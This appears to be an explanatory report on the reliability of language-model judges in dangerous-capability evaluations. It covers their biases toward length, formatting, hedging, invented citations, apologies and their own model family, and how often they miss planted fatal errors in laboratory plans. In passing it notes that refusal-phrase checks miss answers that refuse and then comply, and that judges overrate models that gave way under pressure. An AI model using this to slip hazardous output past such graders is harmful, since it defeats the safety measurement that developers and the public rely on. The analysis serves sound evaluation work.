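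A rambling hazardous plan with every step right could be as dangerous as a concise one, so evaluators usually don't want to measure clarity. If the 2026 judges also penalize padding in hazardous plans, they would score the rambling plan too low, whereas an older judge such as Gemini 2.5 Pro might score it too high. An evaluator who changes judges between model releases could then mistake a difference between the judges for a change in capability.

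*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges but not in the fourth. It notes that measuring a judge's accuracy against human preferences can obscure such differences.

Layout can matter more than length. Soumik also paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, with the headings and bullet points chatbots often use. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and GPT-4o was again nearly neutral at +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The formatting may have made the text a little easier to read, but not enough to explain the judges' preference.

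### Confident mistakes and hedged truths

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) was the first large test of hedging, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its judge models are old. It added phrases of certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but") to answers to factual questions. The judge marked each answer on its own as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer, so tone should have made no difference.

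GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were worded neutrally, 91.2% when they expressed certainty and 73.7% when they expressed doubt. On correct answers from another system, hedging lowered its acceptance rate by 6.6 percentage points instead of 19. With hedging, Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate on the first set fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. Most of the judges accepted neutral wording most often, so they penalised hedging without rewarding confidence.

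Unlike the judges, the nine human annotators were about equally accurate whatever the wording, at 87.3% for neutral answers, 87.3% for answers expressing certainty and 87.0% for answers expressing doubt. But one of the hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which nearly withdraws the answer that follows. The judges may therefore have rejected some answers because of the phrase's literal meaning.

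In more recent experiments, Yin, Wu and colleagues (*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, 2026) changed both answers in each pair, making the wrong one assertive and the right one hesitant, then asked three judges to choose the right one. Other versions added invented authorities or professional formatting to the wrong answer. Each figure below is the share of 500 pairs in which the judge chose correctly, and guessing would score 50%.

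| Judge | Wrong answer assertive, right one hedged | Wrong answer cites invented authorities | Wrong answer professionally formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 91.2% |

Tone had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The other two judges erred about 7% of the time, but the published results include no neutral version for comparison, so some of those errors may be unrelated to tone. These figures also give context for Soumik's markdown result. Formatting swayed judges heavily when two answers were equally good, but seldom when one was wrong and the judge could recognize the error.

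A judge's instructions also affect how much it favours assertive answers. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers more assertive shifted outcomes towards it by 0.04 to 0.11 under a standard prompt. The shift was at most 0.02 under the most resistant of three prompts and 0.08 to 0.14 under the least resistant.

These results suggest that tone matters most when the judge can't easily check the content. Suppose one recipe gives the proving time for dough as exactly six hours in a hot kitchen, and another gives it as "probably about ninety minutes, though a cold kitchen will need longer". A baker would prefer the second and see the hedge as useful information, because proving time depends on temperature.

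If the rubric specifies a proving time of one to two hours, a judge can check both recipes against it. If the rubric requires only a "workable" proving time, the judge needs enough knowledge of baking to tell what is workable. Without that knowledge, it may overrate the first recipe, which gives a precise but wrong number with no sign of doubt, and underrate the second, which is correct but sounds unsure. FUSE's harm criteria are similarly loose. They cover how complete and practical an answer is but don't list the correct steps for each question.

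Underrating the hedged plan is the more dangerous error for a safety evaluation. It could also distort trends, because developers have been training models to express uncertainty more honestly. In the 2024 study, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, this fell to 22.8%. An evaluator relying on that judge could conclude that the more capable model was the weaker one.

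No public experiment has varied only the hedging in hazardous plans. An evaluator could easily run one by adding or removing hedges in plans that experts have already graded and checking whether the judge's scores change.

### Invented sources and apologies

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, invented sources misled judges much more than an assertive tone did. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99% of the time against an assertive falsehood but only 79% against one with invented sources. Both tests drew their questions from the same collection, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain the difference. Gemma 4 did no better than guessing.

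Warning the judges about cited authority raised Claude's accuracy to 91% and Gemma's to 75%. When the researchers instead asked Claude to review its own verdict for bias, its reply usually identified the source as invented and the claim as false, but still described the original choice as unbiased.

Other studies found the reverse. When Lukassen and colleagues added made-up citations to answers, judges chose those answers less often. Among eight judges that return a probability instead of written text, a typical judge's accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the citation was on the better answer. It rose to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, but only because the judge avoided citations. The 2026 language-model judges were also biased against better answers with citations.

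The quality of the fakes may explain the disagreement. Yin and colleagues had a model work institutions, citations and scholarly jargon into the wrong answers, and a manual check of 50 examples found that they read naturally. Some citations in the other study were implausible, which might reasonably make a grader trust an answer less. Jargon may also affect scores on its own, since a judge can give credit for technical keywords whether or not the method behind them works. An evaluator can't assume that references will consistently raise or lower a score.

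An apology can also sway safety judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 which of two answers was safer. The answers dealt with misinformation, self-harm, toxic language and sexual material. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so neither was safer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, a net preference of 97 percentage points. The net preference was 83 points for GPT-4o and 76 for GPT-4o mini. Command R preferred the copy without the apology by 49 points.

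The effect was much smaller when the answers really differed. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 12 with GPT-4o mini. Those are still large shifts for a sentence that doesn't change how harmful an answer is. Made-up sources lowered win rates by up to 8 points, and longer rewordings changed them by less than 2.5 points.

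A good validation result would not have ruled this out. If most safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the hardest to sway.

GPT-4o mini is also the judge in FUSE, where its safety scores were far too high for models that gave way under pressure. It might rate a model as safer than an expert would if the model apologises or objects before giving out information. That would fit the pattern in the defence scores, but so would a general tendency to give high marks, and Jin and colleagues didn't test the first explanation.

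Apologies can also change FUSE's harm results before the judge is involved. According to Jin and colleagues, a program searches the first 500 characters of each answer for explicit refusal phrases and counts the answer as a refusal if it finds one, even if hazardous information follows. The published refusal rates may therefore be too high, and the harm scores leave out answers in which the model first refused and then complied.

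### Judges and their own model family

A judge that gives high scores to models from its own family may be scoring them accurately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted reference score from the judge's score for its own answers and counts only the excess as bias. Without a reference score, researchers can compare several judges on the same answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that how biased a judge looks toward its own model family depends on the comparison used. The study used four families of open-weight models from 2024 and 9,312 pairwise judgments on general prompts, and no judge graded its own answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality. By that measure, Qwen's judge looked strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi's looked fair (−0.004), but Qwen's answers were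 the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest.

The researchers then asked whether each family got more support from its own judge than from the other three. Qwen's answers got 0.620 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the others. Yi's answers got 0.497 from the Yi judge and an average of 0.421 from the others. Both judges had the same bias of about 7.6 percentage points, but the weakness of Yi's answers had hidden its judge's bias. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

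Familiar wording may account for much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, with each token (a word or part of a word) roughly twice as probable on average. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. If familiarity causes the bias, which this result doesn't prove, a judge could favour its own family's answers without identifying their source. Removing the model's name from an answer might then do little to reduce the bias.

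Newer models still tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and knowing which model had written the answer didn't explain the difference. The effect varies a good deal between judges. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

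FUSE provides the only direct evidence on hazardous material. On a sample of 360 harm answers, GPT-4o mini scored those from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges did. For the other model families, the gap was between 1.4 and 2.6 points, so GPT-4o mini gave GPT answers roughly 5 to 6.5 extra points out of 100. The comparison is fairly clean because none of the five other judges came from a family that FUSE was testing. However, the baseline is other judges rather than experts, and those judges could have been too harsh on GPT answers.

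An advantage of that size could change the ranking because the 12 models' average harm scores are close together. GPT-5.4 ranks fifth for severity, with 75.2 points. If all four GPT models gained about 6 points from the judge, removing that advantage would lower GPT-5.4 to about 69 points, in eighth or ninth place.

Favouritism makes a model look more dangerous on FUSE's harm scale, where extra points indicate greater danger, but safer when the judge is deciding whether an answer is acceptable. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found modest favouritism of the second kind among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model's answers failed. A developer that grades both kinds of test with one of its own models could therefore overstate both a new model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards.

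## Can a judge notice a small mistake that ruins a plan?

Suppose a student writes a ten-step procedure for measuring how fast the enzyme lactase breaks down milk sugar. Nine of the steps are right, but step four says to warm the enzyme to 95°C instead of 37°C, which inactivates it within minutes. A rubric with one point per step gives the procedure nine out of ten, even though anyone who followed it would measure no enzyme activity.

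Evaluators can reduce the risk that a judge misses a fatal error by listing such errors in the rubric, as Anthropic did with the 18 critical failures in its virology trial. But a list covers only the errors its writers thought of, so evaluators still depend on the judge to notice any others. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct public test of this on hazardous material. The best judge preferred the same answer as chemical weapons experts in 88% of pairs, but it caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted.

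### Keyword rubrics and anchored comparison

The simpler of the study's two methods is a *keyword rubric*. A strong model writes many answers to a question, and the specific terms that keep appearing in them, such as temperatures and reagents, become the rubric. An answer's score is the number of those terms it contains.

For the lactase assay, the list would probably include 37 degrees, the reaction temperature, and 95 degrees, because heating is a common way to stop the reaction. A procedure that heated the enzyme to 95 degrees first and then ran the reaction at 37 would earn both points. Kaunismaa and colleagues saw this weakness in high-scoring procedures whose steps came in a physically implausible order. A keyword rubric also deducts the same amount for every missing term, whether the error would slightly lower the yield or ruin the whole procedure.

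The other method, *anchored comparison*, has a judge read the answer side by side with a reference answer, called an anchor:

1. For each question, the researchers collect ten anchors, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.
2. A language model reads several anchors and names three or four subgoals that they share, each with a weight. For the assay, these might be preparing the solutions, running the reaction and measuring the product.
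3. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the tested answer and one anchor in random order. On each subgoal it writes at least four points about details on which the two differ. Each point has to begin with what the judge knows about that detail, before it says which answer did better.
4. The judge scores both answers on each subgoal, from 1 (very unlikely to work without major changes) to 5 (very likely to work as it stands).

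The final score depends on the differences between the two:

$$S = 4 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{g} w_g\,(t_{g,a} - r_{g,a})$$

Here $t_{g,a}$ is the tested answer's score on subgoal $g$ when the judge reads it next to anchor $a$, $r_{g,a}$ is the anchor's score, $w_g$ is the subgoal's weight, and $n$ is the number of anchors. The result runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors.

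Unlike a keyword rubric, this method can penalise an error that nobody foresaw, and the judge can penalise a serious one more heavily. But the total is still a weighted average, so good marks on other subgoals can offset a fatal mistake. Suppose the three subgoals of the assay have weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, and the anchor scores 4 on each. The procedure that destroys the enzyme scores 4, 1 and 4, for a total of $4 + 0.5 \times (1-4) = 2.5$. A vaguer procedure with no wrong steps, which scores 2 on everything, gets 2.0. The procedure that destroys the enzyme gets the higher total even though the judge noticed the mistake and gave that subgoal the lowest possible mark.

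### What the experts preferred

To test the two methods, the researchers gave the experts 120 pairs of answers, 30 for each of four tasks. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and a further-trained version of Llama. The experts rated which answer would be more useful to a novice, using an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The study took about a week and cost $20,545.50, or roughly $171 per pair.

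| | Anchored-comparison judge | Keyword rubric | Choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference as the experts | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Rank correlation with the experts' ratings | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% | not tested |

The rubric matched the experts on only about four more pairs than a rule of always picking the longer answer, and it reflected the strength of the experts' preferences less well than that rule did. Longer answers were usually better in this sample, so any method that gives credit for detail would have looked fairly good.

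The judge's lead over the rubric is large enough to take seriously. With 120 pairs, the 95% interval around 88% is roughly 82% to 94%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the pairs cover only four tasks. Each pair also seems to have had only one expert rating, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have agreed.

The researchers got the 88% by having the judge compare the two answers in each pair directly, without anchors, so the figure doesn't quite validate anchored comparison itself. It shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with these instructions, is good at choosing between two procedures. The experts weren't asked whether a score of 5 out of 8 means the same thing on one task as on another.

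After the trial, the researchers also cut the judge's points per subgoal from ten to four and added a warning about unit conversions. They tested the new version on the same 120 pairs. The original version had agreed with the experts 87% of the time, so reusing the pairs hardly matters here.

After giving their own ratings, the experts graded the judge's reasoning. They put 86 of the 120 transcripts in the top two of five categories and only five in the bottom two, one of which was a blank that the researchers had included by accident. The experts complained that the judge sometimes got numbers wrong when it corrected an answer's chemistry, and that it sometimes made overly charitable assumptions about an answer it had already decided was better. A judge that makes such assumptions is likely to excuse a fatal mistake in an otherwise excellent plan.

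### Half of the planted mistakes

For the *planted mistake* test, GPT-4.1 rewrote answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to include several technical errors, without marking where they were. The researchers set how subtle the errors should be, from level 1 (almost absurd) to level 6 on a scale that goes up to 10. In the lactase assay, a level 1 mistake might be to run the reaction at 200 degrees, and a subtler one to run it at 50. The researchers left out the highest levels because those changes were often too small to count as errors.

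The judge then compared each altered answer with a different answer from Claude, and another model read the judge's reasoning to decide whether each mistake had counted against the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 50.9% of the mistakes overall and 72.6% at level 1, where the mistakes were meant to be almost absurd. The next-best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 34.3% overall. The keyword rubric caught 10.5%, as expected, since it registers a mistake only if the mistake removes a term on its list.

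Gemini was warned that a single wrong substep could ruin the whole procedure and was told to check every one, so a lack of warning doesn't explain why it missed these mistakes. It may have missed some because it was comparing two answers and was told to skip any detail on which they agreed. With as few as four points per subgoal, it could also easily have used them all on other differences.

A judge that gives consistent reasons doesn't necessarily catch more mistakes. When the researchers repeated the same comparisons, 81% of the points Llama 4 Maverick made matched across runs, compared with 77% for Gemini, but Maverick caught at most 34.3% of the planted mistakes.

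The judge's true detection rate could be higher or lower than 50.9%. GPT-4.1 may have written some changes that a chemist would consider harmless, in which case the judge was right to ignore them and its true rate is higher. The rate may be lower for mistakes made in good faith, because a language model may more easily notice a mistake that another model inserted into a finished text. The study also doesn't report how often the judge objected to correct details, which makes 50.9% hard to interpret.

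### How 88% and 51% fit together

A judge doesn't have to find every mistake to pick the better of two answers. Suppose one lactase assay contains six mistakes and another contains two, and a judge has a 50% chance of catching each mistake. It will find more mistakes in the worse assay about 86% of the time, and the same number in both about 11% of the time. If it picks at random when the counts are tied, it will choose the better assay about 91% of the time.

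Many of the pairs in the expert study probably differed this much. In 76 of the 120, the two answers came from different models, and in most of those one model was clearly stronger. The judge could also use clues other than mistakes, such as missing steps or a lack of detail.

The judge is less reliable when two answers are close in quality. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated comparisons between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models and checked how many of the judge's points agreed between runs. Agreement was 76% when the other answer came from Llama, 63% when it came from DeepSeek-R1, and 60% when both came from Claude. If two otherwise excellent assays differ only because one destroys the enzyme, the judge's choice depends on whether it detects that mistake.

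Deciding whether a plan would work is like that last case, because the judge can compare the plan only with the facts. If a judge catches each fatal mistake 51% of the time, independently, it will miss all the mistakes in a plan with four about 6% of the time, but it will miss the mistake in a plan with only one 49% of the time. The best protocols in Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial already had only two critical failures. So a judge like this becomes less reliable as models improve, and it is least reliable when the evaluator most needs to know whether any fatal mistakes are left.

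### Published procedures and faulty references

Kaunismaa and colleagues also scored procedures known to be good. They took benign syntheses from a chemistry journal that has experts vet its procedures. For each article, they had a model write a question that the article would answer, and they built the anchors and rubrics from models' answers as usual.

| | Published article | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
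|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rubric (share of terms) | 40% | 82% | 40% |
| Anchored comparison (0 to 8) | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

A vetted procedure scores no higher on the keyword rubric than an answer from Llama, and much lower than one from Claude. The rubric's terms came from models' answers, so it mostly measures how much an answer resembles what a strong model would write. If strong models share a misconception, an answer that repeats it earns points. The researchers caution that this test probably exaggerates the problem, because models are likely worse at research-level syntheses than at the questions in the main study, and so produce worse rubrics.

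Anchored comparison ranks the three sources correctly. But procedures from a vetted journal scored 4.6, only slightly above parity, so the judge considered them about as good as the models' best attempts. This may be partly because the anchors were often much longer than the tested answers.

The judge misses mistakes that appear in both the anchor and the tested answer, because it skips details on which they agree. If both assays heat the lactase to 95 degrees, neither loses a point. The researchers argue that the anchors needn't be correct because they only serve as a fixed point of comparison, but this holds only for mistakes in the anchor alone, which raise every tested answer's score by about the same amount. The planted-mistake test wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the researchers dropped any mistake that the other answer also contained. Shared mistakes may be fairly common.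 The anchors were the answers that scored best under the same method, so any errors left in them are disproportionately ones that the judge can't detect.

### Errors in laboratory protocols

Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and there are more recent results on harmless protocols. The best-known test that uses such protocols is BioLP-bench. Its author, Igor Ivanov, took a set of common laboratory protocols and added one critical mistake to each, along with changes that don't affect the outcome. The model has to identify the change that would make the experiment fail, which is very close to what a judge of hazardous plans has to do.

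Scores are low. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 12.5% and 25%. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a model from an earlier generation, has the highest score on LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* page, which collects published results. Its 37% is about level with the 38% that graduate students scored in Ivanov's human baseline.

Li and colleagues tested newer language models on the faulty protocols they collected for *LabCompiler*. The models had to name the type of defect and repair it, and the repairs earned up to 100 points.

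| Planted defect | GPT-5.6 Sol, type named | GPT-5.6 Sol, repair | Claude Opus 5, type named | Claude Opus 5, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | 80% | 39 | 78% | 39 |
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 73% | 53 | 79% | 61 |
| Two steps that conflict | 48% | 55 | 54% | 56 |
| Instruction made vague | 48% | 27 | 47% | 25 |

The lactase mistake belongs in the second row, where both models do fairly well. The first row is more worrying because the models usually detected that a step was missing but often couldn't supply the right one. They may have detected a gap without identifying what was missing. A judge with this weakness might deduct a point for incompleteness but miss that the plan can't work.

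This benchmark includes the student teams' own errors as well as planted ones, so it also offers some evidence on whether planted mistakes resemble real ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right type for 51% of the planted defects and 44% of the students' errors. Its average repair score was 36 on the planted defects and 40 on the students' errors. The real errors were harder to classify but no harder to fix, so planted ones seem a tolerable substitute, at least for the kinds of mistake that students make.

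Experienced scientists make different mistakes, many of them in technique that nobody writes down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test called TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates transcribed 52 protocols they had used themselves. They wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing errors such as a poor way of breaking up a sample. However, each question also describes how the experiment failed. A judge reading a plan gets no such hint, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can find the error unprompted.

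### Errors in scientific papers

Papers are longer than most protocols, and researchers have tested newer models on them in more detail. The results vary enormously with the model and the instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. These are the shares of errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers:

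| | One-sentence request for a referee report | Detailed checking instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |

Gemini found three times as many errors when it had detailed instructions on what to check. Judges of hazardous plans usually have instructions about awarding points, and a model matching a plan to a rubric may not look for anything else. An evaluator could have the judge search for fatal errors in a separate step before scoring.

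The type of error also matters. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors and 76% of the mathematical ones, but only 18% of the citation errors, in which the paper misreports what another paper found. A reader can catch many numerical errors from the text alone, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, but has to know or look up what the other paper says to catch a false citation. Catching a wrong temperature in a laboratory procedure usually takes outside knowledge too. Nothing else in the lactase assay contradicts the 95 degrees, so the judge has to know what temperature suits the enzyme.

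Looking up the cited papers helped where the models had little knowledge of the field. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to fetch and read cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage on the machine learning papers, where some models caught almost 60% without being required to fetch the cited papers, apparently because they had already learned that literature in training.

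Missing information is even harder to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the most of any system. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. The equivalent in a plan is a procedure that reads smoothly but leaves out a step an expert would expect.

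A model can also detect an error but leave it out of its final judgment. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system, built on a small model, that reported 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers. Its working notes contained some of the errors missing from its final reviews. An evaluator who reads only a judge's score could not tell that this had happened.

Older results on this subject now look too pessimistic. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 91 real errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model then, o3, found 21% of them. On *FLAWS* (November 2025), a benchmark of planted errors, GPT-5 scored highest, at 39% with ten guesses per paper.

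A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, ran a newer model on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in mathematics or computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55%. Google's full system found 90% by dividing each paper into parts and using more computation on the difficult ones. They were more lenient than Son and colleagues in deciding whether a reported error matched the real one, so the rise from 21% isn't all progress, but a person checked every match. Both the 55% and the 90% came from the same model, which suggests that a model judging a long plan can do much better than it does in a single read from top to bottom. Proofs are a favourable case, however, because everything needed to check one is often on the page. Only five of the 91 errors in SPOT concern reagents or experimental set-up.

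### False alarms

A judge that objects to everything will catch every mistake, so detection rates are close to meaningless unless the researchers also report how often the judge objects to something that is right. Several of the studies above omit this figure. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were valid.

*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for biological protocols of up to seven steps. Of the 2,649 protocols in the test, 1,304 contained at least one error, and a language model wrote most of the errors.

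| | Flawed protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% | 0.62 |
| Med-PRM, adapted | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.66 |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% | 0.84 |

Med-PRM, which other researchers built to check medical reasoning, flagged nearly every protocol, so its flags don't help identify the flawed ones. Its F1 score is still higher than those of GPT-6-luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen. F1 is a poor guide here because half of the protocols were flawed, so flagging everything catches every flawed protocol and is right half of the time.

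BioPRM, a small model that the researchers trained for this task, did much better than the general-purpose models. However, its training errors were made in the same way as the test errors, so it might do less well on errors that people make. It was weakest on mistakes in which a step needs something that no earlier step has prepared or that is no longer available, and it found and correctly labelled only 49% of these. It did slightly better on wrong values, a separate category that includes the temperature in the lactase assay (an F1 of 0.66 against 0.60).

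Some of the false alarms may be genuine flaws, because the researchers took many of the "sound" protocols from an existing collection without having a biologist review them again. Zubeldia and colleagues checked each complaint about an unaltered paper before counting it as wrong, and most of their systems then had false-positive rates below 10%. Jayaram and colleagues, however, found less satisfaction with accuracy when they asked authors at two computer science conferences about feedback from an earlier version of Google's tool. Over 90% called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other called it mostly or entirely factual.

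In tests of hazardous plans, false alarms are more dangerous than missed mistakes because they make workable plans look useless. Missing a fatal mistake only makes a plan seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose 5 of 100 plans would work, and a judge has GPT-6-luna's error rates from the table. It passes about 26 plans, of which 3 would work, and rejects the other 2 workable plans. A judge with Qwen's rates passes about 51 plans, including 4 or 5 of the workable ones. Qwen catches far fewer mistakes, but it is the better screen if experts are going to read whatever the judge passes, though they would have about twice as much to read.

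## Can a judge grade work beyond its own knowledge?

A judge that overlooks the 95 degrees in the lactase assay may have read carelessly, or it may lack knowledge of what temperature the enzyme tolerates. Better instructions can make a judge more careful, but they can't supply a missing fact unless someone who knows it includes it.

If a judge can write a working plan itself, it can compare the plan it is grading with the one it would have written. If it can't, it may still be able to check a plan, just as most people can't guess the code of a combination lock but can tell whether a given code opens it. If it can do neither, its score has to rest on something other than whether the plan works, such as how detailed the plan is or how professional it sounds.

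### What makes checking easier than producing

Checking is easier when there is a test to run. Someone who couldn't have written a program that sorts names can still run it on a jumbled list and see whether the names come out in order. A reference answer helps too, because the judge only has to compare two texts. Without a test or a reference, a judge can sometimes check a long piece of work one step at a time. A reader who couldn't have found a proof may still be able to confirm that each line follows from the lines before it.

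A judge often has none of this help when grading an untried plan for a hazardous laboratory procedure. Evaluators can't safely carry out the plan, and if it takes an unusual route, nobody has a reference for it. The steps depend on facts about materials that the plan doesn't state, and a step that is right on its own can be wrong because of an earlier one. For example, adding yeast to milk is a sound step in a bread recipe unless the previous step was to boil the milk.

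Cyber evaluators are better off, at least when judging whether an attack worked, because a practice network responds to the agent's actions.

### Judges on questions they got wrong

The clearest evidence that how well a model judges depends on what it knows comes from finance, a harmless field. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025), six language models answered 160 finance questions written by professionals and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, and those who marked the finance answers were the professionals who had written the questions. Five of the six models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

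The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts when it marked single answers as correct or incorrect.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | The same, with expert's reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | The same, with expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
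| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges agreed less with the experts on questions they had themselves answered incorrectly, and four agreed much less. This alone is weak evidence that a lack of knowledge caused the poor grading, because hard questions may be hard to grade for other reasons. They also attract fewer correct answers, which affects kappa whatever the judge does. But an expert's reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same answers, so GPT-4o could evidently read and compare them well enough once it had a correct answer to work from.

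Having the judge work out its own answer first didn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o had to choose the better of two answers to a question it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. It presumably tended to choose whichever answer repeated its mistake.

On average, the judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, so some of the drop may come from this bias. All five judges date from 2024. A current model could answer many more of these questions and would probably grade the answers better, but evaluators would still have the same problem with questions it couldn't answer.

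### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

Krumdick and colleagues also had people edit the correct references to reach a wrong answer in the same style. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none. Their overall kappa was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong one.

Wrong references can easily get into a test. The mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and GPT-4 had written their reference answers. The researchers found that 15 of the 40 reference answers were wrong or used invalid reasoning. But experts don't have to write every reference themselves. When GPT-4o wrote the references and people confirmed they were correct, kappa was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for human-written ones.

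Even a correct reference doesn't help if the judge doesn't use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers to factual questions and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This tendency is useful when the reference is wrong, but it might also lead a judge to reject a workable plan that relies on a fact contrary to its training, even when the prompt includes that fact.

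In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges could see while checking text that other models had written from source documents. Three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the text, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the source document. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing source.

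When judges of news summaries saw the original article, a smaller share of their complaints were false, but also showing them a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain in precision. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, and the judges may have treated departures from the reference as errors. A judge given a single reference protocol could make the same mistake with a plan that uses a different method. The equivalent of the source article would be a record of what happens when someone follows the plan, which doesn't exist for an untried plan.

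### Three legal judgments and a generous judge

In 2025, three language models took the written part of the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The official committee marked the judgments they wrote. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments. They report giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

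| Author of the judgment | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee's marks for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's marks for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed by the committee's marks and passed comfortably by the judge's. The judge's marks were about 63 points higher on average, roughly three times the offsets in FUSE. The judge also gave Bielik, a small Polish model whose work the committee considered barely coherent, nearly the same marks as the other two.

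The faults the committee found in the judgments included provisions that don't exist, real provisions that don't apply, and, in GPT-4.1's case, a legal problem that wasn't in the facts. The judge largely overlooked these faults, so it badly misjudged whether the two larger models' law was sound. Its scores for their style and language were close to the committee's, at 8 out of 10 compared with 7. The committee members said they had also found the judgments convincing at first, and noticed the faults only when they read more closely.

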